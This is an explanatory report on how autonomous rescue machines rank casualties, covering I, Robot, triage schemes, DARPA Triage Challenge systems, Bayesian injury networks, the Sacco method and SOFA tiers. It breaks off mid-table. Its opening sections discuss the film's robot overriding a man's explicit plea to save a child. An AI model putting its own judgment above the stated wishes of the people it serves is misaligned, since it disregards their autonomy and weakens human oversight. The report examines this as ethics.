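# How autonomous emergency systems should rank people, and whether predicted survival can override stated wishes

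## What choice does a machine face when it cannot save everyone?

When an emergency puts more people in danger than rescuers can reach, someone must decide whom to help first, and help may come too late for others. Doctors have sorted the injured this way, a practice called triage, for about two centuries. A rescue machine could also do this. In this report, a rescue machine is any robot or software that finds, assesses, ranks or retrieves people in an emergency, with or without a human in charge. An obvious rule for such a machine is to help whoever is most likely to live, but this rule can conflict with what a person in danger asks for.

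The best-known example is fictional. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the police detective Del Spooner distrusts robots because one saved him instead of a twelve-year-old girl, Sarah. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, which gives the fullest account of the accident, a truck driver fell asleep and knocked two cars off a bridge into the water. Spooner was seriously hurt in one car, and Sarah was trapped in the other, whose driver had died on impact. A passing robot could rescue only one of them. It put Spooner's chance of survival at 45% and Sarah's at 11%. Sarah drowned after the robot rescued Spooner, who was screaming "save her! Save her!", as The Daily Beast's *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions?* quotes him.

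Retellings differ on where the girl was. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), a set of experiments on how people judge robot rescuers, describes a robot that pulls Spooner from a sinking car and leaves a child "in the car", which reads as though the two shared a vehicle. In the film, the girl, Sarah, is in a second car, as Charlotte Lozier Institute's *I, Robot (2004)* also says. The second car matters because a rescuer at a single car might free one person while reaching for the other, whereas the robot would have to make two trips and has time for only one.

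Spooner later concedes that he was the logical choice, but he argues that an 11% chance of survival was "more than enough" to try to save a child, and that a human being would have known that.

That complaint combines two questions. The first is whether the robot should save the person with the higher chance of survival. If Spooner had been unconscious, the robot would still have faced 45% against 11%, and people could still disagree about whether a gap of 34 percentage points is reason enough to leave a child behind. The second is whether what Spooner said should have changed the robot's choice. If both chances had been 45%, the robot would have had no reason based on survival odds to prefer either person, and it is hard to see what reason it could have had for ignoring him.

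These questions can have different answers. Someone might think that the robot should by default save the person more likely to survive, but that this person may give up their priority to someone else. On that view, the robot calculated the odds correctly but saved the wrong person. Someone else might think Sarah should have come first because she was twelve, even if Spooner had begged for his own life.

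The film's official explanation for why the robot could disregard Spooner is the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. A fan discussing *I, Robot* on Movie Mistakes argues that obeying Spooner would have meant letting him drown, so the First Law overrode his order. But disobeying him meant letting Sarah drown, which the First Law also forbids, and the law has no clause about probabilities. One could argue that, since the First Law ruled out both choices, the robot should have followed the order. Someone must have programmed its preference for better odds separately from the Three Laws.

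### Triage

Triage is the sorting of people by who should be helped first when there is not enough help for everyone at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice began on the battlefield. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's armies, insisted on treating the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued that surgeons should put off men whose wounds were slight or probably fatal and spend their time where an operation could save a life. The armies of the First World War made sorting a routine stage in moving the wounded to the rear, and civilian emergency services later adopted it.

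Most disaster triage schemes now use four colours. Red marks people who need immediate treatment to survive. Yellow marks people with serious injuries who can safely wait a while, and green marks the walking wounded. Black marks the dead and, in many schemes, people whom responders judge unlikely to survive with the help available. Some schemes give this last group a separate colour, such as grey or blue, so that nobody mistakes a dying person for a dead one and responders can come back if more help arrives. Under START, a method common in the United States, a responder who finds an adult not breathing opens the airway. If the person still does not breathe, the responder attaches a black tag and moves on. On an ordinary day, an ambulance crew might well try to resuscitate the same patient.

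These colours combine two measures. Urgency is how soon a person will die or get much worse without help. Survival chance is the estimated probability that the person lives if helped now. Red, yellow and green rank people by urgency. Black is based on survival chance, so a dying patient who is unlikely to be saved goes last, despite being as urgent as anyone can be. A hospital emergency department on a normal night can rank people almost entirely by urgency, because everyone will see a doctor eventually and the order only affects how long they wait. Survival chance becomes relevant when some people will get no help at all.

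Ranking people by survival chance alone, though, gives silly results. A man with a broken wrist would go ahead of a woman who is choking, because he is nearly certain to live. A rescuer needs to compare the benefit of rescue, which is the survival chance with help minus the chance without it.

In the crash, both cars were sinking, so the robot could not choose between Spooner and Sarah by urgency. Sarah's 11% chance of survival was also not a medical judgment like a black tag. If TV Tropes is right that her injuries were minor, a paramedic who met the pair on the riverbank would have treated Spooner first and told Sarah to wait. Her chance was presumably low because she would have taken too long to free. If so, the figure depended on the wreck and the robot's abilities as much as on her condition, and a robot with better cutting tools might have reversed the order.

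A separate doubt is whether any machine could produce such figures. In the review Robotics Through Science Fiction's *I, Robot (2004)* (2018), a roboticist recalls taking a whole laboratory to a preview, where one student swore and demanded to be told how the robot would know that. The film never gives a margin of error. If Sarah's true chance of survival were 30%, or Spooner's were 25%, the choice would look rather different. But the moral questions remain even if the numbers are exactly right, so it helps to start by assuming that they are.

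### What people ask for

People in danger do not all want the same thing, and "respect their wishes" can mean several incompatible policies. Three kinds of statement need separate names:

- A *refusal* is a person's statement that they do not want rescue or treatment: "Leave me here. I don't want to be pulled out."
- *Yielding* is a person's statement that someone else should have their place: "Save her, not me."
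- A *plea for another* is a request that rescuers put someone the speaker cares about ahead of others, while the speaker keeps their own place: "My son is upstairs, get him first."

Refusing help, yielding it and pleading for someone else differ in who loses by them. People who refuse or yield both give up their own help, but only the person who yields names who should have it instead. A father who pleads for his son gives up nothing, and if the rescuers listen, the loss falls on whichever stranger the son is moved ahead of.

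Giving up one's place can also harm strangers. In *I, Robot*, only Spooner and Sarah were in the water, so his offer could harm only him. But there could have been a third car in the river, with a driver whose chance of survival was 30%. If Spooner's words only remove him from consideration, the robot should now go to that driver. If they give his place to Sarah, the robot goes to her instead of the driver, even though her chance is lower and Spooner had no obvious right to decide between them.

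Spooner's shout counts as yielding rather than refusal, since nothing suggests he would have turned down help if there had been enough for both. IMDb describes him as wanting the robot to save the girl "instead of him", and TV Tropes describes him as ready to die or find his own way out. His words are less clear than these retellings suggest, since "Save her!" could equally come from a man who hopes the rescuer will come back for him. A human diver would probably guess his meaning from his face and the state of the two cars. A machine would have to guess too, and would need instructions for what to do when it was unsure.

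Most people in danger also wish to be saved, though many never get to say so. That wish cannot be used to rank them, because nearly all of them share it and every ranking leaves it unmet for someone. No account of the crash reports Sarah saying anything, but she presumably wanted to live. If so, the robot saved a man who was telling it not to, and in doing so went against both the only stated wish and Sarah's unstated one.

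### Two ways of judging the choice

A utilitarian judges a choice by the total good it produces, which in rescue usually means lives or years of life saved. They give no special weight to who receives the good or to how the rescuer feels about leaving someone. The robot in the film reasons almost entirely this way, and Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, uses the film to ask whether utilitarian robots are feasible.

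Deontologists judge choices partly by duties and rights that a better total result does not automatically outweigh. Sundvall and colleagues say the stance emphasises that the ends do not justify the means. In a rescue, deontologists focus on each person's claim, which is a moral entitlement to be considered for help. Others must weigh that claim, and the person may be able to give it up.

A utilitarian who considered only the chances of survival, 45% for Spooner and 11% for Sarah, would try to save Spooner. Counting years of life instead of lives would change that only if Sarah had more than four times as many years left as he did. His plea matters to a utilitarian only to the extent that it affects the outcome. It might, since the film shows him surviving with nightmares and a lasting hatred of robots, but his misery would have to be very great to outweigh the difference in their chances.

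A deontologist can give Spooner's plea direct weight. If he had a claim to be rescued, he may also have had the right to give his place to someone else. Other deontologists might reply that a rescuer still has a duty to a drowning man who shouts something in a panic, or that two people with equal claims should have equal chances, regardless of their odds of survival or what either of them shouts.

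The crash is less like the trolley problem than it seems, though Robotics Through Science Fiction and others often treat it as one. In that thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Diverting it kills someone who was safe, and the usual deontological objection is to the killing. Sundvall and colleagues point out that trolley cases set a utilitarian action against a deontological refusal to act, so a dislike of acting can be mistaken for a moral principle. In the river, both people were already in danger, both options were rescues, and doing nothing would have helped no one, so a rule against killing does not tell the robot which car to swim to.

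### Why it matters that the rescuer is a machine

Human rescuers have always faced this choice, and people forgive them a good deal. If a diver with seconds to decide swims towards a child because a man is screaming, hardly anyone would ask what policy the diver followed, because it was a single decision made under pressure.

A machine has a policy before the accident happens. In *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, Mukerji distinguishes robots that merely execute their code, "without any leeway", from robots like the film's hero Sonny, which can reason about their rules and choose to disobey them. Designers of the inflexible kind must decide which rules to encode. Mukerji adds that designers of a robot like Sonny must still decide how to set it up before leaving it to itself. Either way, people make the moral decision in an office, perhaps years before the accident. That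 has real advantages, because they are not in danger themselves and have time to argue, consult the public and publish the answer. But they must decide how much weight to give a plea like Spooner's "save her" before anyone has made it, and without knowing who will make it or why.

A machine's policy also applies to everyone. A diver who lets one man give up his place makes one exception, but a machine that accepts such offers will accept them from the calm and the terrified alike, including a man who feels guilty about the crash and a wife whose husband has told her what to say. If it ignores such offers, it will ignore all of these people, along with a grandmother who decided long ago that the children should go first. The machine also repeats its mistakes. If its software rates trapped children a few points too low, it will do so at every crash.

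The film's robot also chooses without hesitating, which is part of what horrifies Spooner. Real robots can hesitate, as the roboticist Alan Winfield found at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes a small robot with a "consequence engine", a program that predicts the results of its possible actions. The program made the robot step in when another robot, standing in for a human, was heading for a hole. It saved a single stand-in every time. With two at once, it often saved one, usually the one slightly closer, and occasionally both. In 14 of 33 trials, according to the New Scientist report that Gizmodo quotes, it lost so much time choosing between them that both fell in.

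Winfield calls the robot minimally ethical and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Its trouble with two stand-ins was similar to the deadlock in the First Law, because it had a duty to prevent harm but no settled way to choose when it could not prevent all of it. A crude rule such as "go to the nearer one and do not turn back" would probably have saved more of them, but it would also have ranked them, by distance instead of chance of survival.

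## What can rescue machines judge and decide today?

Winfield's robot in Bristol only had to tell which of two stand-ins for people was nearer. At a real disaster, a machine would have to find people in basements and crushed cars, work out what is wrong with each one, and rank them. Operators have sent robots into disaster sites since 2001, when several searched the World Trade Center, but mostly as remote-controlled cameras. The best evidence of progress since then comes from a competition that ended in Texas in November 2026.

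### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the Triage Challenge over three years to find out whether robots and software can help medics who face more casualties than they can treat. The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre near College Station.

In the contest described in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams first took separate tests in finding casualties, spotting severe injuries within five minutes, describing injuries in more detail, and measuring heart and breathing rates from a distance. In the first two tests, teams earned points for speed and lost points for false alarms. The best teams then sent their machines out alongside human medics. Half of the score for this stage depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, and another fifth on how many severely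 injured people the medics treated before they "died". The rest depended on whether the team gave each casualty the right evacuation priority and picked the right people for the first vehicles out.

Choosing who goes in the first vehicles is a smaller version of the choice in the river, because everyone else has to wait. DARPA scored this choice against a correct answer based on the casualty's medical state.

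RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with drones and three robot dogs, won the $1.5 million grand prize for saving the most lives alongside medics. DARPA also had two medics work without machines, as a baseline. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while the medics working alone found about half. One scenario simulated a tornado at an open-air market, with people trapped in buildings, basements and cars. TecnoAndroid gives two different casualty counts for this scenario, 54 and 34, so the proportions are safer to quote than any count.

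Finding everyone instead of half is a large improvement, though some of it may come from the head start the drones give by mapping the scene before the medics go in. It is an improvement in searching, so it is little evidence that the machines rank people in the right order. The order hardly matters for the casualties the unaided medics missed, because ranking can't help people who haven't been found.

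Infobae reports that RoboScout's operators used manual control for almost 40% of each run. DARPA gave 15 bonus points to teams whose machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, so RoboScout's team only just qualified.

RoboScout's closest rival, DART, used only drones. According to TecnoAndroid, they were very fast but could assess each casualty only once, whereas RoboScout's machines kept returning to people. Five minutes before the end of the last scenario, RoboScout's side paused treatment to review its priorities and caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding. Any ranking goes out of date, and a machine that cannot reassess people will leave them at their initial rank.

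RoboScout's evacuation priorities come from software that the team calls Morty. According to Infobae, Morty uses statistics from real trauma cases to calculate a priority for each patient. Derek Paley, the team's leader, told Herschbach (2026) that it is an "inference engine" that combines historical data with live observations. It estimates things the sensors cannot detect, including triage status and evacuation priority, from what they can.

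### From sensor readings to a diagnosis

*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot dogs and drones used by Chiron, a competing team with members at Carnegie Mellon University. The machines carried some mix of colour and thermal cameras, radar, laser scanners and microphones. Separate programs each look in this data for one of nine signs: severe bleeding; trouble breathing; injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs; and whether the person's eyes, speech and movement suggest that they are alert. Another program matches reports from different machines that concern the same person.

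Taken one by one, these readings can be absurd. One program may report an amputated leg while another, which looks only for blood, reports no severe bleeding. Chiron therefore feeds them all into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Here the nodes are the nine signs. Every node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete description of a casualty:

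P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Engineers would normally learn such tables from data, but no suitable data on mass-casualty incidents existed. The team instead interviewed three emergency-medicine experts and converted their answers into probabilities. When the experts said "almost always", as they did about the link between losing a leg and severe bleeding, the team assigned a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. It gave looser associations 0.4 to 0.6, and set the probability that someone with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7.

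*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) explains that information flows both ways along the network's arrows. Suppose, for illustration, that one casualty in five has a head wound, and that one in ten of those without a head wound have their eyes closed. If the robot sees closed eyes, the probability of a head wound rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.64, where 0.7 is the probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes.

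The same arithmetic handles missing readings. If the robot sees a head wound but a car door hides the person's eyes, the network gives a 0.7 probability that they are closed. If the robot sees neither the head nor the eyes, the network averages over both possibilities for the wound. The probability that the eyes are closed is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, so they are more likely to be open. The calculation takes less than a millisecond on a cheap computer, but it gives the usual answer for a casualty with these symptoms, even when the casualty is unusual.

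Chiron tested the network in the first round of the challenge, on two courses with a total of 20 casualties. The robots missed one of them. The table gives the number of correct answers out of the number given.

| Sign | Robot alone | Robot with network |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 of 12 | 12 of 19 |
| Trouble breathing | 5 of 6 | 16 of 19 |
| Head injury | 0 of 0 | 15 of 19 |
| Torso injury | 0 of 0 | 11 of 19 |
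| Leg injury | 8 of 14 | 11 of 19 |
| Arm injury | 3 of 14 | 8 of 19 |
| Eyes | 0 of 1 | 8 of 19 |
| Movement | 0 of 0 | 8 of 19 |
| Speech | 3 of 8 | 7 of 19 |
| All signs | 25 of 55 | 96 of 171 |

Rusiecki and colleagues summarise this as a rise in triage accuracy from 14% to 53%, counting every unanswered question as wrong. Most of the gain comes from answering more questions, since accuracy among the answers the system gave rose only from 46% to 56%. In the head-injury row, the robot had no direct reading for any casualty, yet the network got 15 of 19 right. This may be due as much to the number of casualties with uninjured heads as to any skill at diagnosis.

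Still, a medic would probably prefer 96 correct answers to 25 if the screen shows which ones are guesses. Chiron is well documented, but it is not the strongest system. It finished fourth of 11 teams in that round, and in the 2025 round DARPA gave it 357 points and DART 728.

"Triage accuracy" here means accuracy in identifying symptoms. Assigning a colour takes a further rule, for example that anyone with severe bleeding or trouble breathing is red. To estimate a patient's chance of survival, a system would also need data on what happened to similar patients. Chiron's network produces no survival estimates like the film robot's 45% and 11%. Morty's trauma statistics might allow such an estimate, but the medics receive only a priority and a colour.

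### How reliable are the readings?

Severe bleeding can kill within minutes, and a rescuer can often stop it, so it is the sign a triage machine most needs to get right. Without the network, Chiron's robots judged it correctly 6 times out of 12, no better than chance. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the University of Pennsylvania's entry. On the team's own test images, the best of three image-recognition methods was right about severe bleeding 50.5% of the time. The best methods for other signs were more accurate, at 83.5% for head injuries and 80.6% for whether the eyes were open.

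In its first year, the Pennsylvania system used a neural network to estimate heart rate from video. The results often looked plausible, but the team later found that the network tended to output 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was. That error is small for healthy volunteers, but a casualty in shock may have a pulse of 140, and the same reading would make them look well. The team switched to radar, which works only if the person keeps still, so the robot now asks them to.

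RoboScout measures the pulse with a camera that detects tiny changes in skin colour at each heartbeat. It won DARPA's prize for the most accurate vital signs, but the people it measured were healthy. About 500 volunteers played the casualties in the final, with make-up wounds and fake blood. As TecnoAndroid explains, actors cannot fake an abnormal pulse, so the organisers instead measured people pedalling exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of around 40. A fit person on a bicycle has a fast pulse, but someone bleeding to death also has pale, cold skin, which might stop the camera from detecting the pulse.

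Using actors makes sense. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who ran the programme for DARPA, points out that trauma patients cannot consent to research in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. He also says the teams still have to check their models on real patients.

The British ATRACT project's evidence is limited because it includes no real casualties. The project combines drone video with chest-worn sensors, which soldiers could put on before a battle but passengers in a bus crash would not be wearing. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) filmed healthy cadets as they ran, crawled, limped, collapsed or acted out arm and head injuries. Since the cadets' pulse and breathing were normal, the team altered the readings for three of the acted conditions to resemble those of intensive-care patients. They gave an acted arm injury vital signs modelled on bleeding, and a collapse vital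 signs modelled on cardiac arrest.

The system then named the right action 85.7% of the time. That is six-sevenths, and nearly all the other scores are also multiples of one-seventh, so the test set may have had as few as seven clips. The version with the team's own video model mistook an arm injury for a collapse. These results support the idea that sensors and video complement each other, but a medic could not use them to estimate how often the system would be wrong about a wounded soldier.

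### Which decisions do people still make?

In each of these systems, a person decides whom to treat. Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal in which RoboScout's machines surveyed a staged 13-vehicle pile-up for ten minutes before two medics went in. Coloured pins appeared on the medics' tablets, with photographs and notes such as "amputation". One medic, James Martin, looked at the map, sent his partner to casualty 22 and took casualty 1 himself. The medics also gave all the treatment. The rules of the final required ground robots to stay at least two metres from casualties and drones at least six.

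Marking some people red and others yellow on a map already suggests an order of priority, and a medic with two dozen casualties has little time to question it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms that work with human operators, argues that people should keep both the ability and the authority to judge rescue priorities. Merely approving what the screen shows does not meet that standard. Longo warns that if the system displays a single confidence score and the log records only the operator's approval, the operator will be blamed for an error they had no means of spotting.

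The black pins on RoboScout's map, which mark the dead, come closest to a machine choosing whom to leave, because a medic who trusts them will go elsewhere. START requires a responder to open the airway before giving a black tag. A robot that must stay two metres away cannot do this, so its black pin rests on weaker evidence than a paramedic's tag. According to Longo, another method, the Aerial Remote Triage System, puts people who appear dead in a violet category instead, on the grounds that nobody can ethically classify a person as dead from a distance.

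In Ukraine, soldiers have used remotely controlled ground vehicles to bring back wounded comrades from places too dangerous for an ambulance crew. Like Spooner's rescuer, these vehicles carry people out of danger, but when there is room for only one or two, the soldiers who send the vehicle choose the passengers. Pamplin sees physical rescue as the next step for robots like RoboScout's, and a dangerous one, because moving a person without knowing exactly what is wrong can injure or kill them.

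Software that isn't part of a robot already comes closer to choosing between patients. In many ambulance services, a call-taker reads out scripted questions and a program converts the answers into a priority code. When calls outnumber ambulances, that code largely determines who waits, though dispatchers can usually override it. Longo notes that the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for emergency dispatch and patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. DARPA also held a separate software-only contest, with a top prize of $1 million, that it judged partly on how well programs allocated limited resources among patients. Such programs have to compare patients, which Chiron's network never does because it works on one casualty at a time.

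### What happens to what casualties say?

Researchers do raise ranking as an ethical concern about rescue robots, usually under the heading of fairness. A robot that finds several victims must report them in some order, and even its route can favour some people over others. For example, a drone that recharges in a city centre full of students may find the most people per flight by searching outwards from its base. But most of those people will be young and fairly likely to survive, while older people in the suburbs wait, even though nobody programmed the drone to prefer the young. Researchers also commonly raise safety, privacy, trust, inflated expectations, the replacement of human rescuers and who is responsible when a robot makes a mistake, but they don't usually ask whether the person wants to be rescued.

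Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017) held workshops with rescue workers as part of a European research project, described in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*. The workers worried that robots would come between medical staff and victims, making it harder to carry out triage or give advice. They also worried that a trapped and injured person could be terrified to meet a robot with no human in sight. Someone in that state may not tell the robot what they would tell a paramedic, or may not speak at all.

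Longo goes further than most by arguing that the people a system sorts should be able to contest it. Longo wants them to have access to information about the data, the system's performance and the rules of priority, with support for groups who would struggle to object alone. This could help a community challenge a system before or after a disaster, but it would not help a woman under a collapsed wall who wants the robot to go to her neighbour first.

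A casualty who wants someone else helped first could at least tell the robot, because some of these robots already hold conversations. In the rehearsal that Tucker describes, a robot dog with a large language model asked a casualty to move their arms, took pictures and then said, "I need to assess others. A medic will be here soon." The exchange tested the casualty's responses and offered reassurance. Elsewhere on the course, a man shouted that someone was stuck in a truck and could not breathe. This was close to a plea to help another person, and it also gave a location and a symptom. A triage system can clearly use those two facts, but it has no obvious way to take the plea into account.

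In the Pennsylvania system, a robot records what a casualty says, one program transcribes it, and a second checks whether the speech is coherent and whether the person mentions an injury. Spooner's shout of "Save her!" would pass as coherent and mentions no injury, so the report would list his verbal alertness as normal. If that affected his priority at all, it would make him look less urgent, as it would for a man who shouted "Save me!"

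None of the systems described here has a field for refusal or yielding. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whose values triage software should follow, but it takes those values from trusted human decision-makers, not from the casualties. Adding a field would not be hard, because Hughes and colleagues' software already works through a series of yes-or-no questions about each casualty, and "Is this person refusing help?" could be one more. A medic would then see the person's statement before choosing whom to go to, although coherent speech would not prove that the person had capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. The teams had little incentive to build this, since DARPA's scoring gave no points for it.

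## How is a chance of survival turned into a ranking?

Ranking people by their chance of survival with help can produce a different order from ranking them by how much help improves that chance. Suppose patient A has a 90% chance of living with help and 80% without it, while patient B has a 50% chance with help and 5% without. A ranks first by survival chance, but helping A adds only 10 percentage points, while helping B adds 45. If a hundred rescuers each faced such a pair, about 95 of the 200 patients would live if every rescuer chose A, compared with about 130 if every rescuer chose B.

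*I, Robot* gives only one number per person, 45% for Spooner and 11% for Sarah. These are presumably their chances of survival if the robot goes to them, and they equal the benefits of rescue only if neither could have survived alone. That is a fair assumption for Sarah, who was trapped, but Spooner may have had some chance of getting out of his car. If that chance was 20%, rescuing him added 25 percentage points, still more than Sarah's 11. The robot would have done more good by going to Sarah only if Spooner had better than a 34% chance of saving himself. That seems high for a badly hurt man in a sinking car, but the robot would have had to estimate it, and nothing in the film suggests that it did.

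### START

Most responders at a disaster never calculate a survival chance. START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a series of quick checks that a Californian hospital and fire department devised in the early 1980s:

1. Tell everyone who can walk to go to a collection point. They get green tags.
2. Check whether each remaining person is breathing. If not, open the airway. Someone who starts breathing gets a red tag, and someone who does not gets a black one.
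3. Count the breaths of anyone who was already breathing. More than 30 a minute means a red tag.
4. Feel for a pulse at the wrist. No pulse means a red tag. (Some versions instead press a fingernail and check that its colour returns within two seconds.)
5. Ask the person to do something simple, such as squeeze a hand. Anyone who cannot gets a red tag, and anyone who can gets a yellow one.

This takes under a minute per person and needs no equipment. But everyone with a red tag has the same priority, so a crew with one ambulance and five red-tagged patients must choose among them some other way. The tags also don't take into account how many ambulances are coming or how long it will take to free someone who is trapped.

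### The Sacco Triage Method

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, William Sacco and Michael Navin designed a method to fill those gaps. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) explains that a responder gives each casualty up to four points for each of three signs and adds them up.

| Points | Breaths per minute | Pulse per minute | Best movement |
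|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1–9 | 1–40 | Stiff bending or straightening in response to pain |
| 2 | 36 or more | 41–60 | Pulls away from pain |
| 3 | 25–35 | 121 or more | Reaches for the source of pain |
| 4 | 10–24 | 61–120 | Obeys commands |

Someone who takes 16 breaths a minute, has a pulse of 50 and obeys commands scores 4 + 2 + 4 = 10.

A formula then converts the score into a survival chance. For blunt injuries, such as those from car crashes and falls, it is:

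survival chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.72 × score − 3.38))

A score of 4 gives a 37% chance of survival, 8 gives 91% and 12 gives 99.5%. The separate formula for gunshot wounds gives 13%, 71% and 97% for the same scores. Navin and colleagues fitted these curves to the records of 99,369 patients from Pennsylvania's trauma centres, choosing patients whose ages matched those of American soldiers killed in Iraq. When they compared a patient who lived with one who died, the score at the scene ranked the survivor higher more than nine times out of ten. Many of those comparisons were easy, since 96% of the patients with blunt injuries lived. The registry also left out people who died before reaching a hospital, some of whom a rescue machine would encounter.

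The method also requires estimates of how fast people get worse while they wait, which no registry records. Eleven trauma experts therefore estimated how each score would change every half hour over six hours, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then estimated again. They estimated that a gunshot victim with a score of 8 would stay at 8 for the first hour, while one with a score of 7 would fall to 5 within half an hour, lowering the chance of survival from 54% to 23%.

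The last step is a linear programme, a standard technique for finding the best plan within fixed limits. Let P(s, t) be the survival chance of someone whose first score was s and who leaves for hospital in period t, and let V(s, t) be the number of such people the plan moves in that period. The computer looks for the plan with the largest expected number of survivors, which is the total of P(s, t) × V(s, t) over all scores and periods. The plan cannot move more people in any period than the vehicles can carry, or more people with a given score than there are at the scene.

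The resulting order puts the people who lose most by waiting first, rather than the sickest or the likeliest to live. For gunshot wounds and a 90-minute journey, these are the people with scores of 7, 6 and 5. People with 8 or more can wait, and people with 4 or less go last because they will probably die on the way. If casualties are still at the scene an hour later, those who began with 8 and 9 move to the front. A casualty's rank can therefore rise or fall without any treatment, simply because of how many ambulances have arrived.

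In one of the team's simulations, 60 gunshot victims had scores from 2 to 8, and ambulances could take 20 of them every half hour. The Sacco method produced 17.0 expected survivors, and START produced between 10.5 and 12.2, depending on the order in which crews took the red patients. When ambulances could take only six people every half hour, Sacco produced 11.2 expected survivors and START between 0.8 and 4.3, because START filled the early ambulances with people who had little chance of survival.

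These margins are less impressive than they look because the simulated casualties declined exactly as the experts had predicted, and the computer used the same predictions to choose its order. START therefore could not have won. If real patients with a score of 8 sometimes collapse in the first hour, some of the advantage disappears. Two of the three authors also hold patents on the method.

### Three casualties and one rescuer

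One of those patents, Sacco and Navin's *Transportation Mode Determination in Non-Mass Casualty Triage* (2013), includes a simpler set of survival chances and rates of decline, which is enough to work through a small case by hand. Suppose a single rescuer reaches a pile-up with three people trapped. Ana has a score of 8 and will take an hour to cut free. Ben has a score of 7, Cara has a score of 6, and each will take half an hour. Assume treatment starts when a person is freed, and anyone left in the wreckage dies.

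| Time when the person is free | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 83% | 57% | 41% |
| 60 minutes | 57% | 27% | 9% |
| 90 minutes | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| 120 minutes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the rescuer ranks people by their chance of survival at the start, the order is Ana, Ben, Cara. Ana is freed after 60 minutes with a 57% chance of survival, Ben after 90 with 5%, and Cara after 120 with 5%, which makes 0.67 expected survivors. Freeing the worst injured first gives the order Cara, Ben, Ana and 0.41 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.73 expected survivors. The best of the six possible orders is Ben, Ana, Cara, with 0.57 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.89.

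Ben goes first, although Ana is more likely to survive and Cara is in more danger. He is quick to free and would lose most of his chance of survival during the hour it takes to free Ana. Cara is also quick to free, but an early rescue would give her only a 41% chance. Ranking the three by medical condition alone would not reliably produce this order, because it depends on how long each rescue takes.

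Better tools would increase expected survivors more than a better order would here. If the rescuer could free Ana in half an hour instead of an hour, the best plan would yield 1.19 expected survivors, a gain of 0.30. Switching from the worst order to the best adds 0.22.

### SOFA and the pandemic plans

Hospitals faced a similar problem in 2020, when they expected to run out of ventilators. Most American plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It rates the failure of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, so totals run from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. According to *Preintubation Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality* (Keller, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 31 of the 36 states with rules for allocating ventilators used SOFA, including 12 that used nothing else.

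The plans grouped the scores into tiers. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares three widely copied versions. Pennsylvania's plan gave top priority to patients with scores below 6 and the lowest priority to those with scores of 12 or more. The top tier covered scores below 8 in New York and below 9 in Maryland. A patient with a score of 7 would therefore have been in the second tier in Pennsylvania and the first in New York. Two of the plans also lowered the priority of people with serious long-term illnesses.

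SOFA tiers rank people by their chance of survival with treatment, not by how much treatment raises that chance. The difference matters less because the plans applied only to patients who already needed intensive care. If nearly all of them would die without it, the two measures are almost the same. But if some would survive on an ordinary ward, the plan can give an intensive care bed to someone who would have lived anyway, as with patient A.

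The SOFA score was designed to describe a sequence of complications and not to predict outcomes, according to its inventors' original paper, as quoted in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024).

### How accurate are the scores?

A common measure of a score's accuracy is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen patient who died as a worse risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5, and a score that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1. The AUC suits rescue well because the robot in the film had to choose between two people.

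Robert Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators, as Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports. Keller and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger group, and Sherak and colleagues compared COVID-19 patients with earlier intensive care patients. Each team also tried ranking people by age alone.

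| Study | Patients | AUC of SOFA | AUC of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healio | 675 with COVID-19, on ventilators | 0.59 | 0.66 |
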